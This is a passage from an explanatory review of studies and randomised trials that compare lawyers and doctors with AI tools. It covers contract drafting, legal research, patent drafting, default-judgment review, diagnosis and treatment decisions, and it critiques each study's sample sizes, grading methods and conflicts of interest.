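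The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time. AI tools averaged 57%, but individual tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers using AI reached 61.5%, which is better than the average tool but well below the best one.

The best lawyer reached 70%, compared with Gemini's 73.3%. If that lawyer did all thirty tasks, Gemini led by a single draft, 22 to 21. With only thirty drafts, the 95% interval around Gemini's result runs from about 56% to 86%. The human sample was also small. If every tool attempted every task, the tools produced at least 390 of the study's 450 drafts, so people wrote at most 60, an average of two per task.

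The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted, avoiding unnecessary concessions and combining information from several sources. In one task, only a lawyer copied the parties' full details from a screenshot. The AI tools were more consistent in routine drafting. For example, every tool wrote a 10% penalty correctly, while one lawyer wrote 9%. On tasks with high legal risk, 83% of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55% from general tools warned about the risk, but none of the lawyers' drafts did.

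### An Indian consumer dispute

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) had the smallest human baseline, a single lawyer with one year of experience. It compared that lawyer's work with that of five AI models from early 2024 on a case about an insect in a restaurant drink. Fifty law students rated the work for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that a person had written any of it.

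| Task | How the lawyer did |
|---|---|
| Summarising the case | Below all five models |
| Drafting a complaint | Slightly behind Claude 3, the best model |
| Advising the client | Below all five models |
| Finding earlier cases | Clearly ahead of all five models |
| Writing a judgment | Behind the leading models |

A manual check of the research task found that every case the AI models cited was either invented or irrelevant to the facts. This was true even of Gemini, which could search the internet. Hemrajani suspects that the models' training data included little Indian case law.

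Vals AI's October results suggest that this weakness has shrunk, at least in the United States, since all four AI products scored higher than the lawyers on sources. But the two studies also differ in country, tools and lawyers, so the change can't be attributed to better models alone.

Fifty raters can measure the quality of one lawyer's five pieces of work quite precisely, but not how another junior lawyer would have done.

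### Newer models and a practising specialist

Salinas and colleagues used an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to compare the professors' answers with those of newer models. Every model ranked above the professors on average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. The judge agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. However, most of the LLM judges in the German experiment rated AI texts too highly. If this judge did the same, the newer models' lead over the professors is overstated.

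In an April 2026 test, two AI products and a practising lawyer, a special counsel at a large US firm, reviewed 19 commercial contracts. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) reports that three experienced technology lawyers scored the reviews without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the lawyer scored 4.56, the legal AI product Ivo scored 4.52, and Claude for Word (running Opus 4.6) scored 3.50.

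Scores this close on 19 contracts don't establish that Ivo is as good as the lawyer, let alone as good as lawyers in general. BriefGlance calls the test independent, but Ivo's chief executive describes it as a benchmark "we designed". By the article's own figures, the lawyer took about 32 minutes per contract and Ivo under three, so Ivo was about 11 times faster, although the article describes AI as working hundreds of times faster than a human expert.

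Thomson Reuters tested its legal assistant, CoCounsel, on 50 harder tasks. Alexander (2026), who works for the company, writes that each task took CoCounsel less than eight minutes and would take a lawyer an estimated six hours. Attorneys reviewed the results, but the six-hour figure does not come from timing lawyers on the same tasks.

Vendors' tests are a poor substitute for independent ones. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that there is little information about how well widely marketed legal AI tools perform.

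### Whether the lawyers had a fair chance

Many commentators took the first Vals report to mean that AI was now better than lawyers. *Debunking the Myth* (2025), from the legal services company Elevate, rejects that reading and calls for a more careful comparison. One possible objection is that the lawyers were rushed, unmotivated or working outside their field. The conditions varied a great deal.

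| Comparison | Lawyers | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-law questions | 16 professors who teach the subject | Three minutes per answer, no research |
| Vals AI, February 2025 | Lawyers from the legal services provider Cognia | Believed they were doing client work |
| Vals AI, October 2025 | Lawyers experienced in legal research | Two weeks, any tool except generative AI |
| Contract drafts | In-house lawyers with ten years' experience on average | About 13 minutes per task |
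| Indian consumer case | One lawyer with a year's experience | Six hours per task, any resource except AI |
| Ivo's contract reviews | One special counsel | About 32 minutes per contract |

Time pressure is the most serious concern in the study of professors, because writing 90 words in three minutes leaves little time to think. Salinas and colleagues set the limit to imitate office hours, which is reasonable for a study of quick replies to students, but the study doesn't show how the professors would have done with half an hour and a library. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation in India, where the lawyer had six hours per task and still scored below every model on two of the five.

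The professors were probably motivated enough. They knew from their instructions that their answers would compete with AI, and they were probably co-authors, since the paper lists exactly sixteen authors from outside Stanford, at fourteen law schools. In the first Vals study, the lawyers thought the assignments were real. Hemrajani is less sure about the Indian lawyer, who may have guessed that the case was an exercise and so kept the summary short.

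Working outside their speciality doesn't explain the professors' results either. They marked 14 of their 153 answers as covering a subject they didn't teach or needing research, and leaving those answers out barely changed the win rates. That explanation is more plausible for the October Vals report, whose questions covered many areas of law. A securities specialist and an election lawyer would each know some of the answers by heart, but the firm's lawyers had to answer all 200 questions between them.

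Vals AI also suggests that the lawyers scored lower because they tend to write short, practical answers, while its graders compared each answer with a list of required points. Hemrajani similarly suggests that students who had read long AI summaries came to expect more detail. If a client would have been happy with the short answer, these scores overstate the gain from using AI instead of a lawyer. But the nonprofit question shows that a short answer can also leave out something the client needs.

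### What the tests left out

All these tests gave both sides a finished question, but clients often arrive with an incomplete story. In the wine auction case, a lawyer would ask when the man told the auctioneer about his mistake, because German law requires him to rescind without undue delay. An AI system could ask this too, but a test with one question and one answer doesn't show whether it would. Vals AI also told participants which state's or court system's law to search, although working that out can be a large part of the job.

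Nobody had to calm a worried client or negotiate with another lawyer either. The people in the contract study were better at avoiding needless concessions, so including negotiations might have favoured them.

The speed comparisons leave out the time needed to check the AI's work. If a lawyer takes 13 minutes to write a draft and ten minutes to verify an AI draft, the saving is about three minutes. Checking matters because AI errors have already reached the courts. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases in which practitioners had used AI to prepare court submissions containing invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Guo and colleagues also surveyed 72 legal professionals about what would make them use AI more. LawNext reports that 35% put easier checking first and 21% put accuracy first.

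A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whoever drafted it. Even the best tool in the contract study produced unreliable drafts 27% of the time, and a firm can't tell which ones unless someone reads them all.

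## Lawyers with AI against lawyers without it

If somebody has to read every AI draft, a firm may prefer to have its lawyers work with the AI instead of handing it whole tasks. Randomised trials since 2023 have measured how this affects quality and speed. GPT-4 made law students much faster but hardly improved the quality of their work, while later systems improved both. Two trials published in 2026 tested how people performed when they had to work without AI again.

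### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz report what they call the first randomised trial of how AI assistance affects legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, sixty law students at the University of Minnesota completed four tasks typical of junior lawyers' work. Students were randomly assigned to do each task with or without GPT-4, the most advanced general-purpose model then available. They first had several hours of training with it. The three professors graded the work blind on a 4.0 scale.

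| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

On a 4.0 scale, the step from B+ to A− is usually 0.3 or 0.4 points, so even the gain on the contract was smaller than one step. The time savings matter more, because a student who needs 32.1% less time per contract can write about 47% more of them in a week.

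Before they knew their grades, the students correctly picked out the tasks on which GPT-4 had improved quality most, and they expected it to help more with speed than with quality. The METR developers were much worse at judging how AI affected their speed.

These figures are for a model that is now old. Choi and colleagues expected AI to improve efficiency by more than they show, because specialised legal tools were arriving, lawyers would get more than a few hours of practice, and the models were improving.

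### A retrieval tool and a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later kinds of system with 127 law students and six tasks. This is the crossover trial that Barry and colleagues registered. One system, Vincent AI, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a collection of legal sources and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

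Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks by a statistically significant 50% to 130%. They helped especially with complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint.

Productivity figures like these combine quality and time, and can look larger than the change in either. If productivity means points per hour, a student who scores 20% higher in 20% less time is 50% more productive (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5). A student who scores 10% lower in 40% less time is also 50% more productive (0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5). The difference between these students would matter a great deal to a client with one important case.

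The students' analysis was deeper when they used o1-preview. Work done with Vincent contained no more hallucinations, such as invented cases, than unaided work. Schwarcz and colleagues credit Vincent, but not o1-preview, with this advantage. Retrieval should help prevent hallucinations because a model given the text of a judgment doesn't need to recall the citation from memory, though it can still misread the judgment. Schwarcz and colleagues expect larger gains from combining retrieval with reasoning models such as o1-preview.

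The 127 students were split into three groups, so each task has about 42 solutions per condition. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on one task therefore extends about 0.43 standard deviations either way. A moderate benefit could easily fail to reach significance, so the tools may have helped on the sixth task too.

The registration gives a sample of 153, 26 more than the published number. Missing participants weaken the comparison less here than in most trials, because each remaining student worked in all three conditions. Two law firms and the two law schools involved funded the study. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent, gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

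Better models probably explain much of the difference between the two trials' results, but the tasks and students also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress from GPT-4 to its successors. The German experiment, which used still newer models, showed a gain of nearly sixteen points out of 100.

### Highlighting against summaries

Trials of chatbots don't show which kind of help is useful, because a chatbot can produce almost anything a lawyer asks for. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two specific kinds, AI highlighting and one-sentence AI summaries. In the study, 206 law students read legal complaints, looked for particular passages and judged how good each complaint was. Some students had the highlighting, some had the summary, and others had both or neither.

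Highlighting cut the time by 30% without lowering any of the quality measures. Summaries changed neither time nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those who had only the highlighting.

The task probably explains this. A one-sentence summary of the wine-auction dispute might describe an auctioneer demanding payment from a man who had only meant to greet a friend. A student looking for the paragraph on when the man reported his mistake would have to read the summary and then still search for the paragraph. Highlighting can lead the student straight to it. A summary might have been more useful than highlighting for lawyers explaining a long case to a client.

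The kind of highlighting can affect how quickly people check AI summaries. In a 2021 study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Colouring each word by how much weight the model had given it cut the time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds, but marking the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

Two of the 2024 study's four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, and the study used an AI model already in commercial use. The finding that the summaries didn't help is more credible because it wouldn't help sell the model.

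### Checking debt cases with an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested a tool that also leads people to the relevant passages. When a creditor sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Court staff must first check that the papers meet the legal requirements, often in only a few minutes per case. The Stanford team audited 100 such judgments from a California court and found that 37 needed amendments before being granted, four were for too much money and four should never have been granted.

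The AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the file and recommends whether to find each of seven requirements satisfied, with quotations linked to the original pages. The team randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. All had the same 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of twelve cases. The correct answers came from a majority vote of three research assistants who had studied each file.

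With the assistant, students were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They saved 12.6 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case.

This is the only one of the trials that reports how well the AI did alone on the cases the students reviewed. The students saw the same recommendations that the team scored in the AI-alone condition, so a difference between models can't distort the comparison. The table gives percent accuracy over 217 case reviews per arm. Its last column gives the calculated score of someone who approves everything unread.

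| Requirement | Defects | Unaided | AI alone | With AI | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 35 | 78 | 86 | 88 | 83.9 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 86 | 89 | 91 | 88.9 |
| Request matches complaint | 19 | 90 | 93 | 90 | 91.2 |
| Balance owed | 17 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 92.2 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 87 | 92 | 92 | 95.9 |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 1 | 95 | 96 | 98 | 99.5 |
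| Sworn declaration | 0 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Average | | 88.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Before rounding, augmentation is 4.9 points, substitution 4.3 and synergy 0.6. The assistant alone would have produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. Worledge and colleagues say that people and the assistant together generally did better than either alone. Together they did better on four requirements, tied on two and did worse on one, but their overall lead was about nine decisions out of 1,519. If the students and the assistant disagreed on a tenth of the decisions, chance could move that lead by about 1.6 points in either direction, much more than the lead itself.

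The last column shows a more basic problem with using average accuracy to measure the quality of this work. Only 105 of the 1,519 requirements had a defect, so a clerk who approved every file unread would have been as accurate as the students with AI, despite catching no defects. It is better to count missed defects and false alarms separately.

By a rough count from the published rates, unaided students caught about 81 of the 105 defects, and students with the assistant caught about 87. Students wrongly rejected about 154 sound requirements without the assistant and about 84 with it. Most of the gain in accuracy came from having fewer of these false alarms, which spares creditors and courts needless refiling. The people being sued benefit mainly from the six additional defects caught. There is no such breakdown for the assistant alone, so it isn't clear whether the students contributed anything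 to catching them.

The assistant's effect also varied between requirements. When students checked whether the request for judgment stayed within the original complaint, the assistant helped them catch about 18 of 19 defects instead of 11. Their accuracy didn't improve, because they also raised more false alarms. For the debtor's address and the balance owed, students with the assistant missed slightly more defects than those without it.

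Worledge and colleagues think the benefit could be larger in a real court, where staff may have as little as four minutes per case and no checklist. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. An assistant that flagged even some of those would be an improvement. But staff with four minutes also have less time to open the quoted pages, and might simply accept its recommendations. The team plans a year-long study at the court that could show which of these happens.

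### Starting with AI or ending with it

All of these results describe people who have access to AI while they work. A lawyer also has to argue in court, answer a client's question on the phone and notice when an AI draft is wrong. If lawyers learn these skills by doing the work that AI now does, AI could improve their documents while making them worse lawyers.

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this fear at the University of Minnesota in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). According to Midwest Frontier AI, they randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year law students to two groups. One used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only for the final edit. Students in the first group could use the AI to help them identify the rules in a set of legal materials. They later had to apply those rules without AI.

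In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that students who had used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. The researchers had expected early AI use to hurt later performance.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the fear, that anyone who lets AI do the reading understands less of the problem. It is weaker evidence about long-term skill. The students later applied the same rules that the AI had helped them work out, so they may have done better because they started with a clearer account of those rules. To learn whether they could produce such an account themselves for a new area of law, researchers would need to give both groups unfamiliar materials and no AI.

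### Three months with a patent-drafting tool

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the patent trial registered in 2025, which studied practising lawyers over a much longer period. Park (2026) describes how the trial worked in a detailed Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Eleven of the 24 US law firms that the researchers approached took part. Of the 133 lawyers, 90 received InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google, and 43 worked without generative AI until the trial ended. InFlow could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, so the results are an average over several versions.

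The lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings, first about 10 days after joining and again at about 90 days. Those with InFlow could use it both times. Two attorneys from an independent firm graded each draft blind for legal strength, accuracy, completeness and clarity, and for how skilfully it kept the patent's scope broad.

AI access raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days. A gain of 0.34 is equivalent to moving up about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers working without AI. The increase between the two tasks is too small to show that people got better at using the tool, especially since the second task was harder and fewer people completed it.

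Noisy grading probably makes both figures too low. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.59, so by the Spearman-Brown formula their average had a reliability of 0.64 to 0.74. With perfectly reliable grades, the gain of 0.38 would be between 0.44 and 0.48.

### Reviewing a draft without AI

No one could use AI for the third task, which came at 90 days. The lawyers corrected a fictional patent application that the researchers had filled with errors. Some of the errors were "patent profanity", patent lawyers' term for wording that can needlessly narrow what a patent protects, such as describing a feature as essential.

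Lawyers who had spent three months with InFlow scored an average of 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026). Among seniors (lawyers with at least seven years' experience), the gap was 0.45. Juniors had no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Rodchenko, adds that juniors who had used AI had both more strong scores and more weak ones than juniors who had not.

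Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). On this view, senior lawyers can compare each AI suggestion with what they already know about what makes a patent strong, and they learn from the differences. Juniors who lack that knowledge accept or reject suggestions without learning much. This is plausible, but the trial is too small to confirm it.

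Only 24 juniors completed the review, seven of them in the group without AI. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the juniors' estimated gain from AI extends about 0.9 standard deviations either way. Juniors could therefore have gained more than seniors, or lost a good deal. If one of the seven had scored one standard deviation lower, the average for juniors without AI would have dropped by 0.14 standard deviations. The wider spread of scores among juniors with AI is also uncertain, because seven scores give only a very rough estimate of the spread in a larger group.

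For seniors, with about 45 lawyers in one group and 22 in the other, the same method gives an interval from roughly −0.1 to +1.0. An analysis that accounts for differences between firms could narrow it. The average for all lawyers, which is based on the most data, shows no sign that three months of AI use made them worse.

Nearly a third of the lawyers had dropped out by then.

| Task | Completed, AI group (90) | Completed, group without AI (43) |
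|---|---|---|
| Draft at 10 days | 70 (78%) | 35 (81%) |
| Draft at 90 days | 67 (74%) | 31 (72%) |
| Review without AI at 90 days | 62 (69%) | 29 (67%) |

The similar dropout rates are reassuring, because they would have differed if using the tool had made people more or less likely to leave. But they don't rule out bias, since lawyers who found InFlow frustrating may have left one group while the busiest lawyers left the other, making the remaining groups no longer comparable.

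The review task is also harder to interpret as a test of general judgement because AI had written the faulty application. Lawyers who had been reading AI drafts for three months may have learned to spot the mistakes AI tends to make, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgement. Including a faulty draft written by a person would have shown whether their advantage carried over to human work.

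The plan that Autor registered also had lawyers review drafts in both rounds, but in the published trial they did so only at the end. Without an earlier score, nobody can tell how much any lawyer improved or whether the two small groups of juniors started out equally good. The plan allowed for up to 350 participants, which would have made the comparison between juniors and seniors far more informative.

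### Google's part in the trial

Google made the tool, ran the study and paid its direct costs, and all six of Autor's co-authors worked there. Google's in-house lawyers helped write the grading criteria and advised on the cutoff between junior and senior lawyers. The participating firms all draft patents for Google. Autor was a visiting fellow at the company, and its representatives described the paper to Lichtenberg as independent research he did as part of that fellowship.

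Blind grading by an outside firm makes it hard for such interests to affect individual scores, but they could still have affected the choice of tasks and criteria. Firms that depend on Google for business may also have chosen lawyers who were keen on its tools, which would make the results less typical of the profession. A company selling AI tools would at least not have wanted the finding on juniors.

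### Who gains most

In Choi and colleagues' trial, weaker students improved most on the tasks where GPT-4 was useful, while fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time. Junior patent lawyers' drafts also improved more than those of senior lawyers.

Chance can easily produce this pattern. Suppose two equally good students do some tasks without AI, and luck gives one an average grade of 3.5 and the other 2.9. Both then score 3.3 with AI. The student with the lower first grade seems to have gained 0.4 points and the other to have lost 0.2, although AI affected them both in the same way. Choi and colleagues judged skill by students' grades without AI, which can create part of this illusion if the gain is measured from those same grades. The patent trial grouped people by years of experience, which luck in grading can't change, so its result is safer evidence.

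Weaker lawyers can be expected to gain more because a competent AI draft contains much that an inexperienced lawyer would have left out, and less that an experienced one would have. But this means a partner learns less than before about a junior's skill from their drafts. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, argues that firms should measure document quality and staff skill separately, for instance by having staff review a prepared example before they consult an AI. If the result for juniors is right, a firm that looked only at drafts could promote people who can't check the work they would supervise.

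### What the lawyer added

Most of these trials have no AI-alone arm, so they can't show whether the lawyers improved on the AI's work.

On the patent drafts at 90 days, lawyers with InFlow scored 0.38, with the average for unaided lawyers set at zero. The published gain would be the same whether the lawyers improved InFlow's work or made it worse. If InFlow alone would have scored 0.10, they improved its work considerably, and synergy is +0.28. If it would have scored 0.60, they made its work worse, and synergy is −0.22.

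The second case is plausible. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests. These lawyers work or have worked at companies that develop AI, and their remarks weren't about InFlow in particular. But professors who compared short AI answers with their colleagues' had the same preference.

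In the default-judgment study, the AI tool achieved almost all of the gain on its own. Without the AI-alone figures, a reader might have credited the gain to the students' careful checking.

Choi and colleagues graded 240 pieces of work. They could have added an AI-only arm by having GPT-4 write ten drafts for each of the four tasks, which would have increased the grading by 17% and taken none of the students' time. Researchers have to add such an arm while the tool still exists, and it may be too late for InFlow. Google never released it as a separate product and has since built its features into other tools.

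## Doctors, AI and doctors using AI

Several medical trials have tested AI alone as well as doctors using it, which most trials with lawyers have not done. On written cases, doctors using AI have usually done better than unaided doctors, but no better than the AI by itself. The benefits are harder to see with real patients, who rarely arrive with all the relevant facts written down.

### Radiologists and an X-ray classifier

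In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, a much older technology than today's chatbots. It gave a probability for each condition. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The standard for a correct answer was the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

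The classifier had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with a condition had an 85% chance of receiving a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Only 22% of the radiologists did better than the classifier. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was very low and fell when it was intermediate, and these effects cancelled out.

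The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while having no cough makes cancer more likely. An ideal combination of the radiologists' judgements and the AI's predictions would have reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements could have improved on the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

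### GPT-4 on six diagnostic cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned fifty US doctors to two groups (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and one could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases.

The cases described real patients, with their history, examination and laboratory results. They had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers replaced terms that would reveal the answer, describing "livedo reticularis", for instance, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

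For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps, such as tests. Two doctors graded every answer without knowing which group it came from.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that count against them | 6 |
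| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Only two of the 19 points depend on the final diagnosis, so a doctor who gets it right but writes brief notes can score lower than one who gets it wrong but discusses the evidence fully.

The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for those with it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case and mixed its 18 answers in with the doctors' for grading. It scored 92%, with an estimated lead of 16 points over unaided doctors, but with so few answers the interval runs from 2 to 30. A 16-point lead equals about three of the 19 points available on the grading scale, which GPT-4 could have gained by listing more findings, without diagnosing any better.

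GPT-4 working alone also had the advantage of a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds. The doctors had no training in prompting, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a chatbot at most once before. Part of the gap may therefore be due to better prompting. Doctors who used chatbots more than monthly gained five points, compared with about zero for the rest, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience mattered.

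The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The researchers had saved the doctors' chats, so they could have graded GPT-4's replies to the doctors' own prompts. High scores would have meant the doctors had good advice and didn't use it.

### Choosing a treatment

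A second trial by largely the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), examined decisions about treatment and further tests. These decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a two-centimetre lump in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but only for repeated scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. The 92 doctors received each of five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers.

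Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7% and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjustment, having GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. The low scores don't mean that the doctors failed, because the rubric gave points for every reasonable answer the experts could think of, and nobody was likely to list them all (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper).

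The rubric rewarded long answers and took no points off for wrong ones. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant. Separately, graders judged that 4.2% of responses written with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 2.9% of the others. They judged the likelihood to be medium for 8.5% of responses written with GPT-4 and 11.4% of the others. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

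These doctors used the same model as those in the diagnostic trial, at around the same time and with only basic instruction, yet they roughly matched GPT-4 working alone. Poor prompting therefore can't fully explain the diagnostic result, unless prompting matters much less for treatment decisions. Perhaps a doctor can add a sensible suggestion to a treatment plan without giving up their own ideas, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means admitting the first one was wrong.

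### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to close the diagnostic gap by designing how doctors and AI worked together. They gave seventy other doctors the same six cases and scored their answers in the same way. This time, they wrote detailed instructions for a custom version of GPT-4, and the doctors only had to paste in the case. The system gave its own analysis, and could then compare it with the doctor's, criticise both and answer questions.

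In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the system's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered first and could then revise. The AI-alone score came from the system's first responses in the AI-first group. The doctors and the AI alone therefore had the same prompt, which removes the main objection to the 2024 comparison.

The table gives percentage scores. Those for the 2023 experiment are medians and the rest are averages. The differences are simple subtractions, without the trials' statistical adjustments.

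| Task and tool | Unaided | AI alone | With AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4, 2023 | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |
| Treatment, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI first | 75 | 87 | 85 | +10 | −2 |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI second | 75 | 87 | 82 | +7 | −5 |

The gap was much smaller with the designed workflow, but the trial doesn't prove that the design narrowed it. Doctors had more experience with AI by 2025, and no group used the ordinary chatbot for comparison. Neither diagnostic trial tested training. The AI-alone average is also based on only thirty responses, so doctors using the system may still have done somewhat worse than the system alone.

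The unaided score also has a weakness, because it came from the AI-second group's first answers, which those doctors knew they could revise. They may have tried less hard at first, and a second look might have improved their answers even without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's output.

The doctor's answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's "independent" analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. A more reliable way to get a second opinion would be to have the system finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

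### Newer models and the value of editing

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the cases from the two Goh trials to o1-preview, the early reasoning model that law students also used. Its median score was 97% on diagnosis and 86% on treatment. On treatment, it scored an estimated 42.5 points higher than the doctors who had used GPT-4.

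Longer answers are unlikely to explain a lead that large. In the treatment trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, so the model would have needed about 14,000 more characters per case to gain that lead through length alone. But different graders marked the new answers, and they may have been more generous. No doctors worked with o1-preview on these cases, so we don't know how they would score with it.

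OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) shows how doctors' contributions changed as models improved. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the grading criteria. Some doctors wrote replies unaided, while others could edit replies from AI models to improve them. The second group improved replies from models available in September 2024, but not those from April 2025 models. Writing chatbot replies isn't a normal part of a doctor's job, so this is better evidence about editing text than about diagnosing patients.

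Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that in at least some parts of medicine, AI alone may come to provide better care than doctors using AI.

### Catching errors and accepting them

More recent studies still find that AI helps doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises pooled analyses from this year in which doctors using LLMs diagnosed better on average than unaided doctors. The size of the benefit varied by model and type of case, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

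In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly without an LLM and 82.6% with one. Of 736 pairs of answers, roughly 110 changed from wrong to right and a little over 20 from right to wrong. Citations made advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. Doctors resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% of the time when it didn't.

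Specialists may be better at rejecting bad advice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention. Even so, the cardiologists made fewer errors with AMIE than without it. The researchers conclude that cardiologists usually spot hallucinations, but the 6.5% can't include any they missed, because it comes from their reports.

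The most experienced doctors may gain less from AI, as in the trials with lawyers. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists had no statistically significant gain.

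### Almost ten thousand patients in Kenya

Higher scores on cases are only useful if patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a medical record system with an LLM and 51 to use the same system without one. The LLM read the officer's notes and automatically gave advice, which the officer could ignore. It cost about four US cents per patient.

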